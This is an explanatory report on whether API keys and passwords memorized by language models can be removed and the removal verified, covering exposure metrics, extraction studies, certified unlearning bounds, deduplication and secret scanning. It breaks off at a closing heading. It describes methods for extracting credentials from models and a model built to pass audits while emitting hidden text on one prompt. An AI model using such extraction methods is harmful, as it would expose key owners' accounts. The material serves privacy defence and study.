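# Can memorized credentials be removed from a language model's weights, and can the removal be verified?

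## What is a memorized credential, and how is memorization measured?

A memorized credential is an API key, password, access token or private key that a language model has retained from its training data. These strings grant access to services. An API key, for instance, identifies the account a program is acting for, and is often the only credential needed to use that account. Language models are trained on public code and web pages, and people leave credentials in both. A model has memorized a credential when it can reproduce the string, or when it assigns the string a much higher probability than a model that never trained on it would. Anyone who extracts the string from the model can then try it on the service.

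Removing such a string from a model is harder than removing it from a database, where an administrator can delete a row and check that it is gone. A language model stores what it learns in a very large set of numbers, and training on each page changes many of them slightly, so the key has no separate entry to delete. Engineers can try to keep keys out of the training data, limit how much the model retains of any single record, or alter the finished model until it stops producing the key. Whether an outsider could check that any of this worked depends a good deal on how one defines and measures memorization.

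### Weights, tokens and training

Those numbers are the model's weights, or parameters. The model reads and produces text as tokens, which are short chunks of characters from a fixed vocabulary. A common word may be one token, while a random key is usually split into many short ones. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again. The program can always pick the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. The probability of a whole string, given the text before it, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

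During training, a program takes a passage from the data, compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The model can learn a password this way just as it learns grammar, because it learns both by predicting the next token. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to suit it to a task or turn it into a chat assistant. A model can memorize keys during either initial training or fine-tuning.

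### How keys reach the training data

Developers often write a key straight into a program because it is quick, and then publish the program. The security firm Truffle Security scanned Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many language models train on, and found 11,908 working keys and passwords, according to the technology news site The Stack. Developers had commonly put keys directly into the pages' forms and scripts. Truffle Security sells tools that scan for exposed secrets, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, but it counted only credentials that still worked, which is much stricter than counting every string that looks like a key.

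The firm's founder-level view of the problem comes from a far bigger scan.

*Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes a scan of every public dataset on Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open training data. The scan covered 187 million files and found 221,303 distinct working credentials in 6,003 datasets. They included 8,557 keys to Google Cloud projects, 8,594 database logins and 349 GitHub tokens, 223 of which could change the code in their owners' repositories. One Amazon key was in code that someone had pasted into a chatbot. A research collection of chatbot conversations captured the exchange, and mirrors of that collection spread the key to about 18 places.

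Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (September 2026) covers The Stack v3, a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories made for training language models. The 543,699 credentials still worked in July 2026, and the median one had been public for 784 days. The same credential often appeared in several files or copied repositories, which makes memorization more likely. The firm counted 1,103,438 separate exposures, about two per credential.

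All of these counts are of keys found in data, and a key can be in a training set without leaving any measurable trace in the model's weights. The counts also exclude keys that no longer worked when the data was scanned, though a model may have memorized those just as well.

### Why a random key makes a clean test

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model has memorized an answer or worked it out. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that correctly answers a request for 2 to the power of 100. The answer may have been in the training data, but a model that can do arithmetic would get it right anyway. They therefore distinguish unintended memorization, which is information about the particular dataset, from generalization, which is information about the process that produced the data. To measure memorization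 alone, they trained small models on uniformly random strings, which have no pattern to generalize from. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

A key of 32 random characters from a 64-character alphabet contains 192 bits, so at that rate it would use the capacity of about 53 parameters, a tiny fraction of a model with billions. The rate is an average, so it does not mean that 53 particular parameters hold the key.

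Real API keys are similar to these random strings because providers generate them to be unguessable. Other text doesn't help a model predict a key, so if a model gives a key a probability well above chance, the key was in its training data.

Only the random part of a key counts as evidence of memorization, because many Google keys start with the same six characters and a model that has learned the format can generate any number of convincing fakes. A password that a person made up may be guessable from other passwords. The key must also be absent from the prompt, since a model can repeat text it hasn't memorized. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) asked a model to repeat passages given in the prompt, and it repeated those from outside its training data at the same rate as those from inside it.

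Cooper and colleagues argue that any claim of memorization requires running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have trained on, as a comparison. They gave the model OLMo 2 32B the opening of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages from its training data. The false-positive rate, which they set from passages dated after its training data ended, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could have been text the model was able to predict without memorizing it. Good comparison text for prose takes work to find and sometimes doesn't exist, but anyone can easily generate a million random strings in the same format as a key.

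### Memorized, extractable, exposed

The strictest common definition is verbatim memorization. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a model has memorized a string if the string follows some prefix in the training data and is the model's most likely continuation of that prefix. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token training passage and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly.

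Extraction means recovering a memorized string from a model's outputs or, for someone with access to them, its weights. Testing a single query can understate the risk, because users can query the model repeatedly. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) therefore defines extraction with two numbers, n and p, where a user who queries the model n times gets the exact string with probability p. If one query yields the string with probability q, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For example, a key with a one in a thousand chance of appearing in each query has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 queries.

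A model can also memorize a string that no one could realistically extract by querying it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on *The Da Vinci Code*, using a later book by the same author as the comparison. By that standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but a user with 100,000 queries could expect to get only 12.3% of it word for word. Some memorized passages had probabilities around 10⁻²¹, and sampling one of those would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. This complicates removal, because a key that never appears in an answer may still have a probability under the model far above chance.

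Exposure is the measure that picks up this fainter kind of memory. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced it together with the use of canaries, random strings that a tester plants in the training data in order to look for them afterwards. After training, the tester has the model score the canary and all the other strings that could have filled its place, and sorts them by probability. If there are N candidates and the true string has rank r, then

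exposure = log₂ N − log₂ r.

Suppose a key is ranked among about a million random strings of the same format, making 2²⁰ candidates in all. Its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20 bits if it ranks first, 10 bits if it ranks 1,024th, and 1 bit if it ranks halfway down the list. High exposure is evidence of memorization because a random key from outside the training data is like any other random string to the model, and would rank first among a million candidates only about one time in a million.

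Twenty bits are enough to show that the model trained on the key, but far too few to recover it. If a key with 192 random bits ranks first in a sample of a million strings, the model could still rank around 2¹⁷² of the other possible strings higher, or none. Testers can extend the scale by fitting a curve to the scores of the sampled strings and extrapolating, as Carlini and colleagues did.

A model can also rank a memorized number first without producing it under greedy decoding. Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a model on it. The model ranked this number first out of a billion possible nine-digit numbers, for the maximum exposure of about 30 bits, and gave it roughly 15 times the probability of the runner-up. The next eight candidates were all slight variants of it. Greedy decoding from the start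 of the sentence would still have missed the number, because the model's most likely first digit was 0. A user who already knew the first few digits would have had a better chance of extracting the rest. In a similar experiment with a social security number, the model completed the number from its first two to four digits.

### What a canary can stand for

Exposure is a property of one string in one training run, and it varies a lot with the details. Carlini and colleagues tested Google's Smart Compose, an email-completion model trained on a billion word sequences. A canary that appeared once in the training data had negligible exposure, and one that appeared 10,000 times reached only 10 bits. A small translation model in the same study completely memorized its canary after four appearances.

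Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, found that exposure depends on more than how many times a canary appears. They fine-tuned several current open models on examples containing four-digit codes as canaries, for which the highest possible exposure is log₂ 10,000, or 13.29 bits. In one model, moving a canary that appeared eight times from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised its median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80 bits. The effect could reverse with a learning rate that shrinks over the run, which is common in practice. Adding other, more frequent canaries also raised the exposure of canaries whose own count had not changed.

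Whether the model could copy the code from its input had the largest effect on exposure. In one set-up, the model read a bank customer's query and answered with a category, a name and a code. When the query contained the code, median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. When the researchers removed the code from the query, so that the model could produce it only from memory, exposure reached the ceiling by 16 appearances.

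A low score for one set of canaries is weak evidence that the model has not memorized a real key, because the key may have appeared later in training or next to more distinctive text. A high score for the real key is much stronger evidence of memorization.

### How common the problem is

In the broadest count, Chu and colleagues ran a secret scanner over about 5.3 million Python code samples from GitHub and found sensitive strings in 939,665 of them, or about 18%. They then tested two small code models, CodeParrot-small and CodeGen-350M-Mono, on the flagged samples that were short enough to process. CodeParrot-small had memorized the sensitive strings in 376,740 samples and CodeGen-350M-Mono in 363,806, each about 7% of the training data.

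The sensitive strings behind the 7% figure include email addresses and IP addresses, so it shouldn't be read as the share of files from which the model produced a working key. An email address is often easy to guess from the author's name a few words earlier. The threshold for "memorized" is also low. Chu and colleagues gave the model the correct text up to each token, measured how often its top guess for the next token was right, and counted a string as memorized if the score beat the average for code that the model had not trained on. That average was a little under 50% for both models, and some unseen files must score above it too. It also came from whole files in other programming languages, which are a poor comparison for a key or an email address.

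Their stricter selection is stronger evidence of memorization. For each of five models, including the larger and more recent Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they collected 10,000 samples with token accuracy of around 90% or more to test their removal method, CodeEraser. A model is unlikely to reach that accuracy on a random string by guessing. The risk depends heavily, though, on how many of the strings are keys and how many are email addresses.

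Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, studied whether a user who sees only a model's text output can extract keys specifically. Most of their evidence comes from three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which they deliberately fine-tuned on code containing 100 keys from each of five providers. On average, they recovered about 35 of every 100 keys from two of the models and 49 from the third. Recovery varied widely by provider, with 65 of the Google keys recovered from one model but only 6 of the OpenAI keys from another. Taking the model's most likely continuation recovered between 28 and 44 of every 100 keys on average, so most of the leakage did not depend on their new extraction technique. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples full of keys is about the most favorable setting for memorization, so these rates are weak evidence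 of how often a model would leak a key that appeared somewhere in trillions of training tokens.

Zhao and colleagues separately tested three deployed models that they had not trained and obtained six keys: three from Qwen3-27B, one from OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 and two from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They found all six on public GitHub pages but, for ethical reasons, did not try them on the services, so it is unknown whether any still worked. Because a long random string does not match a public one by chance, this is good evidence that commercial models memorize some keys and that users with ordinary access can extract them, but six examples do not establish how often this happens.

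### Seeing the outputs and holding the weights

Zhao and colleagues had the least access, seeing only the text the model generated. A provider that serves a model this way can also block answers that look like keys, limit the number of queries and log them. Carlini and colleagues assumed they could also see the probabilities behind the text, which are needed to compute an exposure score. Many commercial services hide those probabilities.

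Someone who holds the weights has none of these limits. They can calculate the exact probability of any candidate string without waiting for the model to produce it, run as many queries as their hardware allows, and train the model further to see whether removed strings return. A filter on the provider's servers doesn't stop them, because it doesn't change the weights. Checking a deletion also depends on access. A customer who asks a provider to remove a key, but can only send prompts and read the answers, cannot compute the key's exact probability, the one score that would show a faint trace of it.

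## What would a guarantee of removal have to say?

Suppose the owner of a leaked key asks an AI company to remove it from a model, and the company replies that it has. The reply could mean at least four things, and how safe the owner is depends heavily on which one the company means.

The weakest guarantee is that the model no longer outputs the key. The company can achieve this with a filter that blocks the string or with further training. Ordinary users then probably won't see the key, but the weights may still contain it. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a July 2025 meeting between researchers and data protection regulators. The researchers agreed that most developers used filters, and that retraining or editing models to remove data was still mainly a research subject.

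The company may instead mean that no known method recovers the key. This gives the owner evidence only about the attacks that testers have tried, which can be much weaker assurance than it seems. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, built a language model that passed the usual audits but produced a hidden text word for word in answer to one reserved prompt. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, argue that testers should also check how easily a model relearns what it has lost. They compared three removal methods with retraining on image classifiers. When they tried to recover the removed material, two of the three methods gave clearly different results from retraining.

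The two strongest meanings of removal involve a comparison with a model that was never trained on the key. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of training data from a finished model. The forget set is the data to be removed, here every passage containing the key, and the retain set is everything else. The retrained reference is the range of models the company could have obtained by training on the retain set alone. In certified unlearning, the company proves that its removal procedure yields models almost indistinguishable from the retrained reference. This gives the owner a limit on what any current or future method can recover. In exact unlearning, the procedure yields models with the same distribution as the retrained reference, and the simplest such procedure is to retrain on the retain set. The owner then knows that the model contains nothing it couldn't have learned from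 the retain set.

### The definition

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted the idea of certified removal from differential privacy, a property of training procedures that limits how much any one record can affect the resulting model. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, state it for a whole forget set. Let U be the model that the removal procedure produces and R a model from the retrained reference. U and R are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if, for every set S of possible models,

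Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R ∈ S] + δ, and

Pr[R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ S] + δ.

The definition covers every possible test because S can be any set of models, such as those that print the key in response to a certain prompt or those from which a certain program can compute the key.

The parameter ε limits how much more likely any result can be after removal than after retraining. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. The parameter δ is an extra allowance for cases where that limit fails to hold. For example, a company that retrains properly but, with probability δ, returns the original model instead would satisfy the definition with ε = 0, even though the key is fully intact whenever the original is returned. When ε and δ are both zero, U and R have the same distribution, which is exact unlearning.

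Guo and colleagues compare U with the company's training algorithm, run without the removed data. Sarmasarkar and colleagues allow any reference algorithm that uses only the retain set. Either reference is enough for the owner of a key, because neither uses the key.

### The bound for one random key

Suppose an attacker wants to recover a key of 128 random bits, and every copy of the key is in the forget set. The attacker has the model after removal, can prompt it, read its weights or train it further, and then gets one guess at the key. If the same attacker is given a model from the retrained reference instead, the guess is right with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, because nothing in the retain set depends on the key and so nothing in that model does either.

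For each possible key, let S be the set of models from which the attacker's method arrives at that key. Applying the first inequality to each of these sets, and averaging over all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, gives

Pr[the attacker names the key] ≤ e^ε × 2⁻¹²⁸ + δ.

If the method makes random choices, averaging over them gives the same bound. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) proved a bound of this kind for differentially private training. With δ = 0, no attack succeeds more than e^ε times as often as the best guess someone could make without the model. This holds even against an attacker who knows every other record in the training data, as *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) explains.

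With ε = 2, the first term of the key's bound is about 2 × 10⁻³⁸. A δ of 10⁻¹⁰ is more than 10²⁷ times larger, so the bound is about one in ten billion, and nearly all of it comes from δ, the allowance for failure. Reducing ε further would give the key's owner almost no extra protection. If δ were 0, ε could be as high as 65 and the bound would still be below one in ten billion.

An ε of 65 would normally count as no privacy at all, because it allows someone who already has the key to tell, almost with certainty, that the model trained on it. Recovering an unknown key is much harder. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks with Rényi Differential Privacy* (Stock, Shilov and colleagues, 2022) describes private training settings that fail to hide whether a secret was in the data but still keep anyone from reconstructing a long one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested several unlearning methods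 that come without proofs and found that their true ε was often at least 50 to 60. Those results are strong evidence that traces of the removed data remained, but those traces may not be enough to reveal a random key.

An attacker may also be able to try many strings on the service. Trying m strings multiplies the first term by m and leaves δ unchanged, so a billion guesses raise the first term only to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

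### What the bound takes for granted

The figure 2⁻¹²⁸ depends on all 128 bits being random. A faulty key generator could make the true figure much larger. Che and colleagues express the requirement through min-entropy, which is h bits if the likeliest value of the secret has probability 2⁻ʰ. They show that, with δ = 0, the chance of extraction in m guesses stays below a chosen risk τ, of at most one half, if

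h ≥ ε log₂ e + log₂(m/τ).

If ε = 2 and an attacker can make a billion guesses, the secret needs about 53 bits to keep the risk of a correct guess to one in a million. A random 128-bit key has far more than that. A password that a person made up might have only 20 bits. An attacker with 10,000 guesses could then have nearly a 1% chance of finding it without the model and up to a 7% chance with it.

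A missed copy undermines the guarantee more than a weak key does. If a copy of the key remains in the retain set, the retrained reference may have memorized it too, in which case making the unlearned model indistinguishable from that reference protects nobody. Che and colleagues accordingly treat anything the attacker could learn from the rest of the training data as part of the attacker's starting knowledge. Missed copies are a realistic concern, since Truffle Security's scan of public code found about two exposures for every working credential. The definition does at least cover all the copies the company finds with one guarantee, whereas the protection that differential privacy gives a single record weakens as the number of copies grows.

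### Why the target is chance and not zero

A retrained model gives every string some probability, including the key. Stock and colleagues give the example of a model that generates random digits, which produces any particular ten-digit phone number with probability 10⁻¹⁰. So a company that pushes the key's probability well below that of similar random strings has gone too far.

Suppose training against a key has made it less likely than random strings, and a tester who ranks it among a million random strings in the same format finds it in last place. In a model retrained without the key, this would happen only about one time in a million, so the key's position is a sign that someone suppressed it. An exposure score would not reveal this, because the last string in the ranking has an exposure of 0 bits, the best possible result. An attacker who holds the weights might not need a list of candidates.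 Training against a key tends to lower the probability of each of its tokens given the ones before it, so in principle the attacker could recover the key by following the most suppressed token at each step.

Indistinguishability also limits how often the removal procedure can produce a model that ranks the key unusually low. Let S be the set of models that rank the key in the lowest millionth of possible strings. Retraining produces a model in S with probability about one in a million, so with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the removal procedure does so with probability at most about 7.4 in a million.

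Stock and colleagues argue that a probability below chance matters much less than one above it, because limiting how likely the secret can become is what protects it. That is reasonable for the private training they studied, which adds noise and doesn't single out any string. Someone with a short list of candidate keys could also try them on the service anyway. The argument is weaker when a company deliberately trains a model against one string, because the suppression can then reveal information about the string.

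### A guarantee about a procedure

Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so the same data can produce many different models. The definition compares the distribution of models from the removal procedure with the distribution from retraining. Nobody can calculate ε or δ from a single file of weights, because either procedure could have produced it.

Requiring only that the weights after removal be close to those of a retrained model can leave evidence of the removed data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a simple linear model in which each training example affects one weight of its own, and that weight is exactly zero if the example was never in the data. If a removal method leaves the weight at a tiny nonzero value, the model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weight can tell that the example was there. Guo and colleagues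 hide such leftovers by adding enough randomness during training.

*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the outcome of unlearning also depends on the order in which a model learned its data. One of its experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same three kinds of response in six orders and then unlearned one kind. Sarmasarkar and colleagues handle this in their audits by defining a separate reference for each starting point and data order.

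The weights alone therefore can't prove the guarantee to the owner of a key. The owner also needs to know that the company ran the procedure it describes, and a company could forge the records.

### Is a retrained model the right standard?

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, object to treating retraining as the "gold standard". They argue that removing data from a model doesn't guarantee control over what it outputs, or vice versa. A model retrained without a particular phone number might still produce it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Their example is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on openly licensed images. It can still draw something like Mickey Mouse, partly because its training data included people's own photographs of the character.

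This objection is serious for cartoon characters and for many facts about people, which a model can reconstruct from related material, but it is much weaker for random keys. Someone who knows the area code of a ten-digit phone number has only seven digits left to guess, or about 23 bits, and a model could plausibly guess the number by chance. No amount of other data helps a model guess 128 random bits. Bogen and colleagues also point out that users can put removed information back through the prompt, but a user who pastes in a key already has it.

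Their distinction still matters for deciding what remedy the owner should get. If the complaint is that the company used the data without consent, even effective suppression of the output may not be enough. In other cases it is. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required Google to hide certain search results in Europe without necessarily deleting the underlying data. The owner of a key mostly wants nobody to obtain it, and may not care whether an expert can tell that the model was trained on it. Guo and colleagues accept that a looser standard than theirs may satisfy a data owner. For a random key, the retrained reference is therefore a sound standard as long as the forget set includes every copy, though it is stricter than the owner needs.

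### The European regulators' test

European data protection law starts instead with what someone could extract from the model. The European Data Protection Board brings together the national regulators that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, which would put it outside that law. The likelihood of getting anyone's personal data out of the model, either directly or through queries, must be "insignificant", given all the means someone would be reasonably likely to use. The opinion applies to a key only if the key relates to an identifiable person, as the key to a developer's own account might.

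The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant". Regulators should consider the cost and time an attack would take, the technology available and who can reach the model, so a public model may need more resistance to attack than a model that only employees can use. They should consider attacks that use direct access to the model as well as attacks through queries. The EDPB also warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

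This test and the retrained reference can give opposite results. An exactly unlearned model could fail the EDPB's test if a missed copy of the key let users extract it. A model that retains a faint trace of the key could pass, even with a large ε, if recovering the key would take an unreasonable amount of effort. The EDPB's standard is closer to what the key's owner cares about, but an assessment based on today's attacks can become outdated as methods improve. The one-key bound covers every method an attacker could use, so better attacks don't make it outdated.

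## Do deduplication and secret scanning keep keys out of the weights?

A developer who keeps a key out of the training data never has to remove it from the model. Developers clean their data in two main ways. Deduplication deletes repeated text, which helps because models memorize a string far more readily when it appears many times in the training data. Secret scanning searches the data for credentials so that developers can delete them or replace them with placeholders.

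### How deduplication treats a repeated key

Suppose one API key appears in the configuration files of three unrelated projects. Each file is 200 tokens long, and the files share only a 30-token line containing the key.

The simplest deduplication method deletes extra copies of identical files. It computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and keeps one file per hash. The three configuration files have different hashes, so all of them stay.

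Near-duplicate deduplication looks for files that mostly overlap. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes a version that uses the MinHash algorithm. The program lists every run of five consecutive tokens in each file. The similarity of two files, or Jaccard index, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. Any two of the configuration files share 26 runs out of 366, so their similarity is about 0.07.

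Comparing every pair of files in a large corpus would take too long, so MinHash estimates the similarity from short summaries. A hash function turns each run into a number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each file. Two files have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard index. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such numbers per file, in 450 groups of 20, and treated two files as a possible match if they agreed on a whole group. For files with similarity s, this happens with probability

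1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰.

The chance that two files are flagged as a possible match is over 99% at a similarity of 0.8, about 30% at 0.7 and practically zero at 0.07. The program then compares the possible matches in more detail and groups those that are similar enough, and the developer keeps one file per group. All three configuration files survive this step as well.

Exact-substring deduplication can find repeated passages inside files that otherwise differ. The program joins the whole corpus into one long sequence and builds a suffix array, which lists every position in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list begins "a", "ana", "anana", so the two occurrences of "ana" are side by side. Repeated passages are always next to each other in the list, so a single pass through it finds them. Lee and colleagues deleted one copy of a repeated passage if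 it was at least 50 tokens long. The line with the key has only 30 tokens, so the key still appears three times.

A lower threshold would catch the key but also cut a lot of ordinary code. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) cites earlier research that found code largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines.

Deduplication works better on longer secrets and closer copies. A private key often fills many lines, enough to pass the 50-token threshold. If two of the projects were lightly edited copies of each other, the near-duplicate method would drop one of their files. But both methods are meant to keep one copy, so the key remains in the data.

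Which copy deduplication keeps can also matter. Some newer training sets include past versions of each file as well as the latest. Chopra ran a deduplication script from BigCode, the project behind The Stack, on the full histories of 306 public repositories. A typical history contained the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Exact matching removed none of them, and near-duplicate matching left about two. The script ignores dates when choosing which version to keep, and it kept the current version of only 40 to 52% of files. If a developer deletes a key from a file, the script may therefore keep an older version that still contains it. When the versions were sorted newest first, the script kept the current version of 94% of files.

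Chopra tracked bug fixes, rather than keys, in 12 Python repositories and found that a fix survived in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. A key that nobody notices probably persists in much the same way.

### How much the number of copies matters

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) measured how often 100-character sequences from the training data appeared in text generated by models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. A sequence that occurred 10 times in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. At that rate, reducing the copies of a key from three to one would make it roughly 27 times rarer in the output. This rate is an average over ordinary web text, and the rate for a particular key could be quite different.

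They also compared two models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. The model trained on a deduplicated version produced about 20 times fewer sequences from its training data than the model trained on the original. In Lee and colleagues' test, the share of generated tokens that belonged to copied passages fell from 1.9% to between 0.14 and 0.19%, depending on the deduplication method. These comparisons counted only passages of at least 400 characters or 50 tokens, so a model could reproduce a 30-token key without affecting either figure.

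Strings that occur only once are harder to judge. Kandpal and colleagues took sequences that a model had generated and ran membership tests on them, which predict whether a text was in the training data. For sequences that occurred once, the tests did little better than chance on average. But the model had memorized a minority of these sequences much better than the rest. When the researchers allowed only one false alarm per thousand, the best test still identified 10% of the sequences that occurred once, a hundred times as many as random guessing would.

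Another drawback of natural text as evidence is that repeated passages differ from unique ones in other ways. Boilerplate, for example, is common and easy to predict. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which texts to plant in the training data and how many times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens of web text. The planted texts included fictional biographies, each with a random ID.

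For the biographies, they measured how often a membership test scored a planted text higher than a text the model had never seen, where 50% is chance. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the larger corpus, the best test reached about 57% for biographies planted once, 69% for four copies, 90% for 16 and 100% for 64. These percentages are for whole biographies, so they don't show how well the model memorized the random IDs alone. The larger model also memorized text after fewer copies than the smaller one, so a much larger commercial model might retain more from a single copy.

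Wei and colleagues found that memorization was weaker when the same texts were planted in a larger corpus. Models that saw the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorized them by the end. The texts were easier to extract when they appeared in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. The researchers recommend using more data and placing sensitive data early in training. Early placement could help with a risky source such as a collection of configuration files, but a developer who can locate an individual key would do better to delete it.

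### Copies that do not quite match

Near copies also increase memorization. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100-token sequences in books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the books. With ten exact copies, a membership test ranked a planted sequence above an unseen one 90% of the time, compared with 59% for a single copy. When the researchers replaced four tokens in each copy after the first, the figure was still 87%. A deduplication rule that looks for 50 matching tokens in a row would miss copies with four evenly spaced replacements.

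In a later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) tested four models and found that a copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced contributed up to about 65% as much to memorization as an exact copy. In one of the models, they also cut copies into 20-token pieces and scattered the pieces through the training data. Each of these copies still contributed about half as much as an exact one.

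The scattered pieces most closely resemble the key in the three configuration files, where a short identical string appears in different surroundings. Shilov and colleagues found that the effect depended much more on shared tokens than on shared meaning, so it should also occur with a meaningless string. The text they planted read fairly naturally, but the results also held for less predictable sequences.

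Near copies are common even in cleaned data. In SlimPajama, a web corpus already deduplicated by document, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 that differed from it by about a tenth.

### How scanners recognize a key

Secret scanners mostly rely on pattern rules that match known formats, such as a provider's prefix followed by a set number of letters and digits. This works well for many API keys but poorly for passwords, which have no fixed format.

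An entropy test looks for strings that seem random, whatever their format. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string's characters that are character i. A string of 16 different characters scores 4 bits per character, and a string that repeats one character scores 0. The test cannot tell a key from other random-looking strings, such as the IDs that the version-control program Git gives to each saved change.

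Scanners often combine pattern rules with entropy tests. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, uses pattern rules for common keys and entropy tests for other strings, and rejects any sample that either one flags. It can also search for words such as "key" and "secret". That search is off by default because ordinary prose uses the same words, but users can turn it on for code.

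A live check tries the candidate string on the service it appears to belong to, as Truffle Security did in the scan that found about two copies of every working key. If the service accepts the string, the string is certainly a real key. A failed check is weaker evidence that the string is harmless, because the service might be temporarily down or reachable only from a private network.

### How often scanners miss

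*A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) tested nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public repositories with 15,084 labeled occurrences of real secrets. The open-source scanner Gitleaks found the most, 88%, but only 46% of its alerts were real. GitHub's scanner found just 6% of the secrets, though 75% of its alerts were real. The tools missed secrets because of faulty patterns, missing rules and skipped file types.

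Even 88% is probably too high an estimate for a whole corpus. SecretBench used 761 patterns to collect candidates, so a secret that none of them matched isn't in the dataset and can't count as a miss. Only 150 of its 15,084 real secrets were passwords.

Newer scanners use trained models that also read the surrounding text. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's small detection model found 96.5% of the tokens belonging to secrets in a test set of code, and that about 75% of the tokens it flagged were correct. It often marked only part of a secret, but a long random key can still be hard to guess after partial removal. For example, removing 24 characters of a 32-character key from a 64-character alphabet leaves an attacker 144 bits to guess.

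The model did much worse on short synthetic examples. It found 71% of secrets when a phrase such as "my password is" came first, and 36% when the secret stood alone. De Bourcy and colleagues also list new key formats and secrets split across surrounding code among its weaknesses. They say the tool is "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee".

False alarms are also frequent. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) used pattern rules and a trained classifier to search chatbot conversations about code for keys. After filtering, 209 conversations remained, and the researchers found real keys in 111 of them when they checked by hand. A false-alarm rate near one half is a serious burden for someone who has to investigate every alert. It is much less of a problem for a model developer, since replacing some harmless IDs with placeholders removes little that a model needs to learn. Developers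 can therefore set their scanners to flag far more than a security team would tolerate.

### What developers of code models did

Published accounts of open code models describe both deduplication and the removal of secrets. *EngGPT2* (2026), which used part of the StarcoderData corpus, says that the corpus's makers removed near-duplicates and worked with the data-labeling company Toloka to remove names, passwords and email addresses. *OpenCoder* (2024) describes deduplicating whole files, both exactly and with MinHash, and then reducing the passwords, email addresses and IP addresses that remained. *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) describes reusing a trained recognizer to replace passwords and keys with placeholder tokens.

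Developers can also ask for their code to be removed from The Stack, according to *CIDR* (2026), which introduces a collection of industrial source code. This helps key owners who know about a leak, but only with copies in their own code.

A second scan can check that redaction worked, but if it uses the same rules, it will miss whatever the first scan missed. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records the activity of AI agents, redacts the secrets it finds in its files and then scans the result again. According to its documentation, its Gitleaks-based rules do not cover passwords, database connection strings, or keys from several cloud providers.

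A corpus can also contain secrets after its makers have filtered it for quality. Chu and colleagues found sensitive strings in about 18% of samples of Python files from one such dataset.

### What the owner of a key can rely on

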